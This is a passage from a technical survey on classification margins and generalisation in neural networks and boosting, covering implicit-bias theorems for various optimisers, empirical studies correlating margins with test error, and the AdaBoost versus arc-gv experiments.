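### Homogeneous networks

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the result to homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without bias terms. If such a network has L layers, doubling all its weights multiplies its logits by 2^L. Lyu and Li therefore define the normalised margin as the smallest logit margin in the training set divided by ‖w‖^L, where ‖w‖ is the norm of all the weights together.

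Apart from a technical condition that almost all networks meet, the theorem has three requirements. The network must be homogeneous. The loss must fall off exponentially as margins grow, as cross-entropy does. At some point, the training loss must be low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. For ReLU networks, the proof covers gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For gradient descent with finite steps, the proof requires networks without the sharp corner that ReLU has at zero.

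From that moment on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never falls. In the two-class case with exponential loss it is

smoothed margin = ln(1/loss) ÷ ‖w‖^L

where the loss is the sum of e^(−margin) over the N training examples. The sum is at least e^(−smallest margin) and at most N times as much, so ln(1/loss) is at most ln N below the smallest margin. For 50,000 images ln N is 10.8. This difference disappears after the division by ‖w‖^L, because the weights grow without limit.

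The proof splits each movement of the weights into a part that lengthens them and a part that turns them. Lengthening multiplies every margin by the same factor, and the division cancels it. Turning lowers the loss without adding any length, so it raises the smoothed margin. More exactly, the relative growth rate of the smoothed margin is at least

L × (rate of turning)² ÷ (relative growth rate of ‖w‖)

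Neither the square nor the growth rate can be negative, so the smoothed margin rises as long as the direction of the weights is changing.

The theorem guarantees less about where the weights end up. Any direction they settle into is a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. The best solution must satisfy the KKT conditions. For a linear classifier it is the only solution that does, but for a deep network others can too, and Lyu and Li point out that it is easy to construct cases in which gradient descent ends with less than the largest possible margin.

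They also trained a convolutional network on MNIST with a learning rate of 0.01. Its normalised margin kept increasing after it had fitted the data, but was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, to compensate for the shrinking gradients, the margin reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs. Training longer also noticeably increased the input margins of both training and test images.

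### Residual connections and normalisation layers

Most image classifiers are not exactly homogeneous. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, is enough to break homogeneity. In a network with output w₁w₂x + w₁x, doubling both weights multiplies the first term by 4 but the second by only 2. If both weights are 1,000 and x is 1, the first term is 1,000,000 and the second is 1,000, so the network is nearly homogeneous when its weights are large.

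*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) builds a theorem on this observation for two-class problems with exponential loss. The theorem requires the network's departure from exact homogeneity to grow more slowly than its output as the weights grow. It also requires the training loss to fall below a threshold, which is stricter for networks that depart further from homogeneity. A normalised margin then rises almost steadily, and the direction of the weights converges. With one further smoothness condition, the limiting direction is a KKT point of the margin problem for the network's dominant part, which is w₁w₂x in the example. The theorem allows any fixed learning rate, provided the loss has first fallen far enough for that rate.

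The theorem applies to ResNets and DenseNets only without batch normalisation, and it does not cover the attention layers of standard transformers. The normalised margin that it tracks is also a poor measure for networks with batch normalisation. When scale-invariant weights grow, ‖w‖ increases and the normalised margin falls, although the network's predictions stay the same. A useful margin for such networks has to divide by a quantity that does not depend on the scale of these weights.

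### Which margin each optimiser favours

Gradient descent favours the margin divided by the Euclidean norm of the weights because each step lowers the loss most for its length. An optimiser that measures step length differently favours a margin with a different divisor. Soudry and colleagues saw an early sign of this on a small two-dimensional dataset, where Adam had not approached gradient descent's maximum-margin direction after two million epochs.

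For the two signed points, an optimiser that moves every weight by the same amount keeps w in the direction (1, 1). The smallest margin there, divided by the length of w, is 0.707. Gradient descent maximises this quantity, which can reach 0.894. The other optimiser instead maximises the smallest margin divided by the largest single weight, which is 1 in this direction.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends this to smooth homogeneous networks trained with a decaying learning rate. As in Lyu and Li's theorem, the proofs show that training tends towards KKT points, which may not have the largest margin.

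| Optimiser | How it moves the weights | What divides the margin it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | along a running average of the gradients | the ordinary norm |
| Signum, and Adam without its small stabilising constant | by steps of similar size for every weight | the largest single weight |
| Muon | by updates that stretch all directions equally within each weight matrix | a norm built from the layers' spectral norms |

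*Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) gives a matching result for Muon on multiclass linear classifiers. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) examines when Muon loses this bias towards the spectral norm.

These results make it harder to say which margin a regulariser should improve. Two optimisers can both enlarge a margin but end with different classifiers, and none of these theorems establishes which classifier has the lower test error. Of the norms in the table, Muon's is the closest to the spectral complexity of Bartlett and colleagues, although spectral complexity also depends on how the weights are spread across units.

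### What a weak penalty does in theory

An explicit penalty allows a stronger guarantee about the final margin than reaching a KKT point, which may not have the largest margin. In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2019) studied cross-entropy plus a penalty on the size of the weights, for any homogeneous network that can separate its training data. They proved that, as the penalty's strength tends to zero, the normalised margin at the global minimum of this loss tends to the largest the network can have.

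The linear example suggests why. To give both points a margin of at least 10, the weights need length 10/0.447 = 22.4 in the direction (1, 2) but only 11.2 in the direction (2, 1), so the penalty on the squared length is four times as large for the worse direction. When the penalty is weak, the weights can be long, and the loss then depends almost entirely on the smallest margin. The penalty therefore favours the direction that reaches a given margin with the least length. A strong penalty keeps the weights short, and the weights that minimise the penalised loss then generally don't point in the direction with the largest margin.

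Wei and colleagues combined this with an existing bound on test error that depends on the margin and the depth but not directly on the width. A wider network can copy any narrower one of the same depth, so its largest possible margin is at least as big, and the bound cannot get worse as width increases.

They also constructed a problem on which a regularised network needs far fewer examples than a rival method. Each input has d coordinates, and only the first two determine its class. In one class these two are (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and in the other they are (0, 1) or (0, −1). The other d − 2 coordinates are chosen by coin flip. Four hidden units, each responding to one of the four patterns, are enough to solve the problem.

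The rival method uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a very wide network learns when its initial weights are large. The hidden units barely change, and training only adjusts how their random responses combine. Wei and colleagues proved that the network minimising the weakly penalised loss has a test error of at most a constant times √(d/n) with n training examples, so the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to d. Kernel classifiers still make a substantial share of errors until they have on the order of d² examples.

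The theorem compares a regularised network with a kernel, not ordinary training with and without weight decay. An unregularised network with smaller initial weights might also learn the four patterns. The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest point of the penalised loss. Wei and colleagues proved that a noisy form of gradient descent does so for two-layer networks of infinite width, but their proof doesn't cover networks of practical size.

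In a simulation, they trained a two-layer network on 200 synthetic examples with and without the penalty, starting from the same large weights, and averaged 20 trials. Both versions fitted the data within about 50 steps, and training continued to 20,000. The penalised network ended with a larger normalised margin and higher test accuracy. The unpenalised network's hidden units were still active on nearly the same examples as at the start, as the kernel describes. The large initial weights favour the penalty in this comparison, since it can shrink them and make the hidden units learn.

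### Why weight decay left the margins of AlexNet unmoved

These results seem to conflict with those of Bartlett and colleagues, who saw no visible change in AlexNet's normalised margins on CIFAR-10 at any strength of weight decay they tested. The theory and the measurement differ in several ways, each of which could explain the discrepancy.

The four AlexNet runs most likely had similar margins because training was too short for weight decay to make the runs differ much. Weight decay can change the balance between loss and penalty only after it has had time to shrink the weights. Without any gradient from the loss, the strongest decay that Bartlett and colleagues used would shrink a weight by only about 6% over 160 epochs, and would need about 2,560 epochs to shrink it to 37% of its size. In the simulation by Wei and colleagues, the penalty was strong enough, and training long enough, to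 shrink a weight by 86%.

The optimiser may also have been approaching the same solution already. Gradient descent without a penalty moves towards a KKT point of the margin problem, and a weakly penalised loss is lowest at the best solution of that problem. If the KKT point that training finds is nearly as good as the best solution, adding weight decay would change the margins little even after very long training. The simulation by Wei and colleagues shows that the KKT point is not always that good, at least when the initial weights are large. Training AlexNet for several thousand epochs at each decay strength would help to separate this explanation from lack of time, because the margin distributions should gradually move apart if time was the obstacle.

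A third possibility is that training never reaches the lowest point of the penalised loss. The penalised loss of a deep network has many local minima, and the theorem of Wei and colleagues describes only the global minimum. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, gradient descent with weight decay enters a neighbourhood of the solutions with the lowest training loss. However, the result is for the squared loss, and minimising that loss means matching the targets as closely as possible, which does not favour large margins. In experiments by D'Angelo and colleagues, networks reached the same penalised loss but had different test errors, which also counts against assuming that training finds the best solution.

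The divisors also differ. Lyu and Li, like Wei and colleagues, divide by a power of the ordinary norm, while Bartlett and colleagues divide by the spectral complexity, and one of these can fall while the other rises. In a single-layer network, the spectral complexity equals the (2,1)-norm. If the layer has one unit with a weight vector of length 4, its ordinary norm and spectral complexity are both 4. If it has two units with perpendicular weight vectors, each of length 2.5, its ordinary norm is 3.54 and its spectral complexity is 5. With equal logit margins, the second layer has a 13% larger normalised margin when the divisor is the ordinary norm and a 20% smaller one when it is the spectral complexity. Weight decay could therefore enlarge the margin in the theorem without improving the one in the plots.

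The theorems also concern the smallest margin in the training set, which may belong to a single image out of 50,000. Bartlett and colleagues plotted the whole distribution of margins, where a change in one image would be invisible. These differences in measurement may well contribute, but they cannot be the main reason if the four networks were nearly identical.

### Modular addition, where weight decay does raise margins

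In *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, Huang and Li (2025) report a case in which weight decay raises both margins and test accuracy. The task is to add several whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and give the remainder after division by p. For example, with p = 12, 9 + 5 gives 2. They trained wide two-layer networks with Muon and varied the strength of weight decay. Some networks used the ReLU and others used a sine function, which suits the task because the remainder repeats with period p.

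The normalised margin is the logit margin divided by the size of the weight matrices, which is measured with different norms for sine and ReLU networks. The experiments used the margin that 99.5% of the training examples exceed, because rare outliers tend to determine the smallest margin. For both kinds of network, this normalised margin grew and test accuracy improved as weight decay increased through a moderate range. With very strong decay, the networks no longer fitted their training data and test accuracy fell.

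The pattern could be clearer here than on CIFAR-10 for several reasons. Modular addition follows an exact rule, and a network can memorise the training sums without learning it. Networks on such tasks sometimes fit the training data long before they do well on new sums, which is known as grokking. Weight decay can then reduce test error a lot by moving the network from memorising the sums to learning the rule. An image classifier without weight decay already gets most new images right, and some of its remaining errors come from ambiguous pictures or labels, which a larger margin cannot fix.

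Huang and Li's experiment also had a better chance than the AlexNet experiment of showing an effect on normalised margins. They increased weight decay until it did harm, whereas the strongest decay in the AlexNet experiment was weak. Their networks have two layers and no normalisation layers, so weight decay acts directly on the function rather than through the effective learning rate. Muon with weight decay also limits the norms by which they divide the margins, up to factors that depend on the size of the network.

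The larger margins may not have caused the higher accuracy. Weight decay changed both, and it might have improved accuracy by helping the networks find the rule, with the larger margins as a by-product. Telling these explanations apart requires changing the margin while keeping other things fixed.

### Choosing a network at random

The theorems on optimisers all assume that an optimiser's preference for some solutions over others helps to explain good test results. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, asked how well a network would do if the optimiser had no such preference. Their hypothetical learner picks its weights uniformly at random from all the settings, within a fixed range, that fit the training data. In the classification version, it only has to classify every training example correctly, however small the margin.

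They proved that this learner still generalises if a much smaller network can explain the data. Suppose that the large network has width W and depth D, and that a small one of width w and depth d is enough. The large network's error on new examples is then, up to logarithmic and some other factors, at most

wdWD/n

where n is the number of training examples. The reason is a matter of counting. A large network can contain a copy of the small one in a few of its units, provided that those units ignore all the others. This fixes roughly wWD weights and leaves the remaining ones, up to about W²D, free to take almost any value. Good solutions therefore make up only a tiny share of all possible settings, but that share shrinks exponentially with wWD and not with the far larger total number of weights. A network that is wrong on a share t of all inputs gets n random training examples right with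 a probability of only about e^(−tn). Once tn is larger than roughly wWD, this probability is below the share of good solutions, and they far outnumber the bad ones that happen to fit. The error t is then at most about wWD/n. The extra factor d arises because small errors in the weights can grow from layer to layer.

If w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, then wdWD is 300,000. This is much smaller than the large network's roughly 10 million weights, but still six times the number of training images in CIFAR-10, before counting the omitted factors. The result therefore gives no useful guarantee for an image classifier. It also assumes that some small network explains the data, and nobody can run the random learner on a network of practical size.

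The theorem does show that the architecture, together with data that follow a simple pattern, can be enough for good generalisation, even if the optimiser does not seek large margins. This may partly explain why adding or removing weight decay often changes test error so little. Real optimisers do not choose at random, though, and the layer-rotation experiments of Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer showed that an optimiser's settings can matter a great deal.

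## Whether margins predict test error across many trained networks

The theorems leave open whether networks with larger margins make fewer mistakes on new images. Researchers have tested this by training hundreds of networks with different settings, measuring each network's margins on its training images, and checking whether larger margins go with smaller generalisation gaps. Such a study can show whether margins predict the gap and, if it measures other quantities on the same networks, whether margins predict it better than those quantities do. It cannot show that raising a network's margins would reduce its gap, because whatever made the margins larger may have reduced the gap in some other way.

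### Rank correlation and confounders

The usual score is Kendall's rank correlation, written τ. For every pair of networks, we check whether the network with the larger value of a complexity measure also has the larger gap. τ is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree. Suppose three networks have gaps of 5, 8 and 12 points and a measure assigns them 1, 3 and 2. Two pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. A τ of 0.5 means 75% of pairs agree, and a τ of 0 means 50% agree, as expected by chance. For margins, a pair agrees if the network with the larger margin has the smaller gap, so a positive τ always matches the theory.

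A confounder such as depth can hide a real relationship. Suppose two shallow networks have margins of 3 and 4 and gaps of 12 and 11 points, while two deep ones have margins of 1 and 2 and gaps of 6 and 5. At each depth, the network with the larger margin has the smaller gap. But in all four pairs that mix depths, it has the larger gap, so τ is (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33.

A confounder can also create a correlation. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, considered a measure that depends only on a network's depth and ranks networks of equal depth at random. It would score a τ of 0.362 on their networks, better than most of the measures they tested. They therefore also compute τ within groups of networks that differ in a single hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training, such as depth or learning rate) and average over all the hyperparameters.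 The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this controlled version, which they call Ψ.

### Margins at hidden layers

Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) reported the best-known positive result in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*. They applied the gradient approximation of the input margin to a layer's activations instead of the pixels. They also divided the margin by the spread of those activations across the training set, so that rescaling a layer cannot change the measured margin.

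They did this at the input and at three hidden layers, and summarised each layer's margin distribution by its median, two quartiles and two outer limits. They then fitted a linear formula to predict the gap from the logarithms of these 20 numbers. They tested it on networks left out of the fitting, using R², the share of the variation in the gap that the formula explains.

| Networks | Number | R² on networks left out |
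|---|---|---|
| Nine-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 324 | 0.96 |

The spectrally normalised margins of Bartlett and colleagues reached 0.70 on the convolutional networks. An estimate of the input margin predicted the gap less accurately than always guessing the average gap on all three sets.

These high scores don't establish that larger margins go with smaller gaps. The formula has 20 fitted coefficients, each of which can be positive or negative, so it could score well even if larger margins at some layers went with larger gaps. In one comparison of three networks, the input margins shrank slightly as test accuracy rose, while the hidden margins grew.

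The choice of networks also makes the task easier. To get small gaps, the researchers used weight decay strong enough in some runs to lower training accuracy, so predicting the gap was not the same as predicting test error. They also trained the networks for a fixed number of epochs, and the 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues points out that the training loss alone can then predict the gap very well.

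*Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) trained 100 convolutional networks on 10,000 images, varying only the scale of their starting weights. Networks with lower test error had larger normalised margins across the distribution, and the area under the margin curve predicted which networks did better. But the starting scale could have caused both the larger margins and the lower error.

### Forty measures on 2,187 networks

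The 2019 study is the most careful comparison of margins with other measures. Jiang and colleagues chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, without augmentation, and stopped each run when the training loss reached 0.01. Fewer than 5% of the networks failed to reach that loss. The rest had almost no training error, so the gap between their training and test error was nearly equal to their test error. Repeats and a second dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), brought the total above 10,000 networks.

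The researchers scored about 40 measures, including the path norm and sharpness, which both appear in the table. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each route from an input to an output, adds up the products and takes the square root. Sharpness describes how easily a network's training error rises when its weights are disturbed. The best version is based on the largest disturbance, relative to each weight's size, that keeps training error at or below 10%. A smaller disturbance means a sharper network.

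| Measure | τ over all networks | Controlled score Ψ | τ when only weight decay differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.741 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.338 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.432 |
| Inverse of the logit margin | 0.124 | 0.121 | −0.211 |
| Weight norm | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.124 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | 0 |
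| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.073 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.388 |

The spectral-norm bound, which resembles the 2017 theorem, mostly ranked the networks in the opposite order to the one predicted. In about 77% of pairs, the network with the larger bound had the smaller generalisation gap, and the correlation was negative for each of the seven hyperparameters. Dividing the product of the layers' spectral norms by the margin did not help, as the score went from −0.559 to −0.570. This comparison changed only the training settings, as a regulariser does, whereas Bartlett and colleagues changed the data.

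Depth explains part of the failure, because a deeper network multiplies more norms together and the deeper networks in this study generalised better. Jiang and colleagues also tried a version based on a sum over layers. This raised τ from −0.909 to 0.909 when only depth changed, and raised the overall τ from −0.559 to 0.102. But the sum ranks networks of equal depth exactly as the product does, so τ was still negative for each of the other six hyperparameters, despite the weakly positive overall value.

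The logit margin was a poor predictor. Its τ of 0.124 means that 56% of pairs fell in the predicted order. The direction of the correlation is also doubtful, because every sign in this row is reversed in the fuller table in the paper's appendix. The design also made good prediction unlikely. The researchers used the margin that 90% of the training images exceed, without normalising it, and stopped every network at the same loss. A loss of 0.01 means a probability of about 0.99 for the correct class, which with two classes requires a logit margin of ln 99, or 4.6. Networks that all stop at this loss cannot differ much in their typical raw margins.

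The study is therefore good evidence that sharpness predicts the gap better than raw logit margins. It did not include margins at hidden layers, and the 2018 study did not include sharpness, so neither shows whether sharpness or hidden-layer margins predict the gap better.

In pairs of networks from the same grid that differed only in weight decay, the one with stronger weight decay had the smaller generalisation gap about 87% of the time (τ = 0.735). In pairs that differed only in dropout, the one with more dropout had the smaller gap 98% of the time. No measure predicted which network in these dropout pairs had the smaller gap nearly as well as the amount of dropout did.

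In the last row of the table, adding random noise of 2 points to every network's true gap cut τ to 0.388 among networks that differed only in weight decay. Noise of that size would lower τ that much if the networks' gaps typically differed by roughly 1.4 points. Weight decay therefore had a small but consistent effect in these networks, similar in size to the gains that Zhang and colleagues found with AlexNet.

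### Settings that reverse a ranking

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argued that a theory should be judged by its worst case, because an average can hide a complete failure in some settings. They evaluated 24 measures this way on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, comparing pairs of settings that differed only in learning rate, depth, width, training-set size or dataset. For each setting they trained ten networks with different random seeds, which gives 100 pairs of networks per comparison, and counted how often a measure picked the wrong network as having the larger generalisation gap. They left out comparisons in which the difference in the gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

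Each of the 24 measures was wrong for all the random seeds in at least one comparison. Most measures worked when the size of the training set changed, although some norm-based ones grew with more data in small, shallow networks. Many failed in most of the comparisons that changed depth. Only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons that changed width altered the gap by more than noise, so a study that keeps the other 3,672 is partly scoring measures on noise.

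Rejecting a measure for one failure among thousands of comparisons is a severe standard, and a measure that fails it may still be useful for choosing between networks. Dziugaite and colleagues found measures that were reliable in a large part of the settings. The standard suits a regulariser better, because someone training one network needs the measure to work in that particular setting.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that a small change in the optimiser can reverse a measure's behaviour. They trained ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, with training sets of different sizes. Under gradient descent with momentum, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. Under Adam with the same learning rate, it fluctuated near 0.1. Under Adam with a learning rate ten times smaller, it started between 100,000 and 1,000,000, then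 fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error barely changed between the three set-ups.

Dividing the path norm by the margin, which gives the inverse of a normalised margin, did not remove the problem. The ratio followed the path norm closely, and it drifted down under momentum and up under Adam after the networks had fitted all their training images.

Scale-invariant weights help to explain this. Zhang and Louis proved that, in networks with such weights, two schedules of learning rate and weight decay can produce the same predictions at every step while the weights differ enormously in size. Margins divided by the norm of all the weights then differ enormously too.

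In one study, a bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training data was much more stable. It ranked MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty and rose smoothly with the share of wrong labels. But it does not depend on how the network was trained, so it cannot reflect an effect of weight decay.

### The 2020 competition and margins in the image

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest, run by Google researchers and others, to find better predictors. Entrants submitted code that took a trained network and its training images and returned one number, which was supposed to be larger for networks with larger gaps between training and test error. The organisers tested the code on eight collections of networks, 550 in all, and ranked the entrants on four that they had kept secret. The networks in each collection differed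 in settings such as depth, dropout and weight decay, and all had almost no training loss.

The score was conditional mutual information, on a scale from 0 to 100. It measures how much the submitted numbers reduce our uncertainty about which of two networks has the larger gap, when we already know some of the hyperparameters. Measures that only detect depth or learning rate therefore get less credit.

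Natekar and Sharma won with a score of 22.9 on the secret collections (*Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, 2020). Their measure combined how tightly the activations of each class clustered, compared with the distance between classes, and how often the network misclassified blends of two training images from the same class. They also tried hidden margins measured on blended images, which scored 13.9. Errors on blended images work somewhat like errors on a substitute test set, so they can predict test error without explaining it.

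Plain input margins predicted test accuracy poorly across the same networks. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, argued that the nearest point where the predicted class changes usually lies in a direction along which real images do not vary. For example, the border pixels of MNIST digits are black in every training image, so the distance to a boundary that can be reached only by changing them is little help in predicting accuracy on new digits. The paper instead measured the distance to the boundary only along the three to eight directions in which the training images vary most. The table lists τ between the average margin and test accuracy.

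| Dataset | Input margin, main directions only | Input margin | Hidden margin, first layer | Hidden margin, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| SVHN | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| CINIC-10, batch normalisation | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| CINIC-10, no batch normalisation | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Oxford Flowers | 0.80 | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Oxford Pets | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
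| Fashion-MNIST | 0.60 | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

The restricted margin did best on six of the eight collections. On the competition's score, it reached 27.0 on the secret collections, which is higher than the winner, and Mouton and colleagues had not used those collections to develop it. This is the best evidence that some kind of margin predicts test error, and that it can do so at least as well as measures unrelated to margins. When Mouton and colleagues used directions in which the images vary less, the prediction got worse, and on CIFAR-10 the correlation became negative.

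Even with this measure, CIFAR-10 networks with two convolutional layers and those with six fell on separate lines, so the same margin corresponded to a different test accuracy at each depth. Another weakness of hidden margins is that the choice of layer matters a great deal. Mouton adds in his thesis that errors in the usual gradient-based approximation of the margin can change the ranking of the networks.

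If these results carry over to training, a regulariser that enlarges input margins in every direction may act mostly on directions that do not matter for new images. Rankings of finished networks cannot confirm this, because they do not show what happens when the training is changed.

### Why a good predictor may not reduce test error

Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate the difference between predicting test error and causing it with the support vector machine, a linear classifier that uses the shortest weight vector giving every training example a margin of at least 1. A theorem bounds its test error by a quantity proportional to the vector's length. Across datasets, a short vector may well predict a low error, because it means the classes are easy to separate. But halving the vector after training halves the bound without changing any predictions, so the length reflects how hard the problem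 is but does not cause the errors.

Large normalised margins in a deep network could accompany low test error without causing it, and comparing networks that differ in only one hyperparameter does not rule this out. For example, a higher learning rate may enlarge the margins, but it also changes the noise in the updates and the sharpness of the solution, and any of these changes could lower test error.

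Correlations within a single training run are even weaker evidence, because many quantities rise along with test accuracy as a network learns, including the size of its weights. In *Neural Expansion* (2026), the distance from a training image to the class boundary, averaged over chosen directions, had a 0.99 correlation with test accuracy over ten epochs of training on MNIST.

To test whether a measure affects test error, one could add it to the loss as a penalty, but Jiang and colleagues (2019) give two reasons why a negative result would be hard to interpret. The penalty may make the loss harder to minimise, so that training fails to improve the measure. Alternatively, the optimiser may already control the measure without the penalty, as Neyshabur and colleagues conjectured for weight norms, and researchers cannot switch off this implicit regularisation to check.

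## Experiments that set the margin directly

Researchers can choose a classifier's margins, train it to reach them and measure its test error, instead of ranking finished networks. They did this first with boosting, whose margin-maximising regularisers Bartlett and colleagues wanted to match for neural networks, and later with small neural networks. In both cases they found classifiers with larger margins but higher test error.

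### Margins in boosting

Boosting combines many weak classifiers, each somewhat better than guessing, into one accurate vote. In AdaBoost, the best-known version, every training example starts with the same weight. In each round, the algorithm trains a base classifier, often a small decision tree, on the weighted examples. With two classes, the edge r of this classifier is the total weight of the examples it gets right minus the total weight of those it gets wrong. Its vote in the final decision is

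a = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

AdaBoost then multiplies the weight of each example by e^a if the classifier got it wrong and by e^(−a) if it got it right, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. A classifier that is wrong on 25% of the weight has an edge of 0.5 and a vote of 0.55. After the update, the examples it got wrong carry half the total weight, so the next classifier has to do better on them.

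The margin of an example is the share of the votes for the correct class minus the share for the wrong one. If three base classifiers hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the votes and only the second is wrong, the margin is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The margin lies between −1 and 1, and multiplying all the votes by 10 does not change it, so it is already normalised.

Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, used margins to explain why AdaBoost often keeps improving after it has fitted its training data. When they boosted decision trees on a dataset of letters, training error reached zero after 5 trees. Test error kept falling, from 8.4% after 5 trees to 3.1% after 1,000, even though the combined classifier then had more than two million decision nodes. Over the first 100 trees, the share of training examples with a margin below 0.5 fell from 7.7% after 5 trees to zero.

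AdaBoost enlarges margins because it weights each example in proportion to e^(−margin), with the margin measured before dividing by the total vote. Examples with small margins therefore get the most weight, and AdaBoost will reduce the margins of other examples to increase the small ones. The same weighting turned gradient descent towards larger margins in the linear example with two training points.

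Schapire and colleagues also proved a limit on test error that does not depend on the number of rounds. Their proof replaces the full vote with an equal vote among N base classifiers, drawn at random in proportion to their votes. If an example has a margin of 0.5 and N is 200, the chance that its margin in the smaller vote falls below 0.25 is at most e^(−6.25), or about 0.2%. A vote with large margins is therefore close to a vote among a few classifiers, and there are not many such votes. Bartlett and colleagues used the same kind of random sampling to cover one layer of a neural network.

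Apart from constants, the limit on test error is the share of training examples with a margin of at most γ, plus √k, where

k = ln n × ln M / (γ²n)

Here n is the number of training examples and M is the number of possible base classifiers. Schapire and colleagues acknowledged that the bound is very loose and becomes meaningful only with tens of thousands of examples.

### Larger margins and more mistakes

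Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, tested the explanation by designing an algorithm to do better on margins than AdaBoost. The algorithm, arc-gv, differs only in the size of the votes:

a = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) − ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the smallest margin in the training set so far. If ρ is 0.3, a classifier with an edge of 0.5 gets a vote of 0.24 instead of 0.55, and one with an edge of 0.3 gets none. Provided the edges stay large enough, the smallest margin tends to the largest possible value. Breiman also proved a sharper limit on test error for votes in which every training example has a margin of at least γ. It is roughly k rather than √k, and it depends only on the smallest margin, so it favours arc-gv.

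In Breiman's experiments, arc-gv produced larger margins than AdaBoost across the whole distribution, but it had higher test error in almost every case. He concluded that the margin explanation "is not complete".

Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the comparison with 500 rounds of boosting. Like Breiman, they used 16-leaf trees as base classifiers so that neither algorithm could use larger trees than the other. They averaged the results over ten random splits of each dataset.

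| Dataset | Test error, AdaBoost (%) | Test error, arc-gv (%) | Smallest margin, AdaBoost | Smallest margin, arc-gv | Tree depth, AdaBoost | Tree depth, arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 | 3.04 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 7.86 | 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46 | 7.69 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 7.23 | 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96 | 1.76 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 7.41 | 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04 | 2.38 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 6.70 | 7.39 |
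| Splice (DNA) | 3.18 | 3.45 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 6.67 | 7.12 |

Arc-gv again had larger margins and more errors, but its trees were also deeper. A deep tree with 16 leaves can single out a few examples by a long chain of questions, and there are many more 16-leaf trees if the depth is unrestricted. The limit on test error grows with the number of possible base classifiers, M, so larger margins need not lower it if the trees are also more complex. Reyzin and Schapire also found that individual arc-gv trees overfitted more. On the breast cancer data, the gap between test and training error was 4.1 points for arc-gv's trees and 3.5 for AdaBoost's.

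Depth explains some of these results better than others. On the digits 1 and 7, the two algorithms' trees were almost equally deep, and their gaps were 2.0 and 1.9 points, yet arc-gv made nearly twice as many mistakes on 5,000 test images. A smallest margin of 0.95 means that nearly all the votes agree on every training image. Such trees may also make the same mistakes on new images, and voting would then correct few of them.

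To hold complexity fixed, Reyzin and Schapire then used decision stumps, which are trees that have a single split. They ran 100 rounds and averaged the results over 100 trials.

| Dataset | Test error, AdaBoost (%) | Test error, arc-gv (%) | Smallest margin, AdaBoost | Smallest margin, arc-gv | Average margin, AdaBoost | Average margin, arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.29 | 4.15 | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
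| Ionosphere | 9.58 | 10.27 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 6.28 | 6.38 | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Splice (DNA) | 6.79 | 7.22 | −0.07 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

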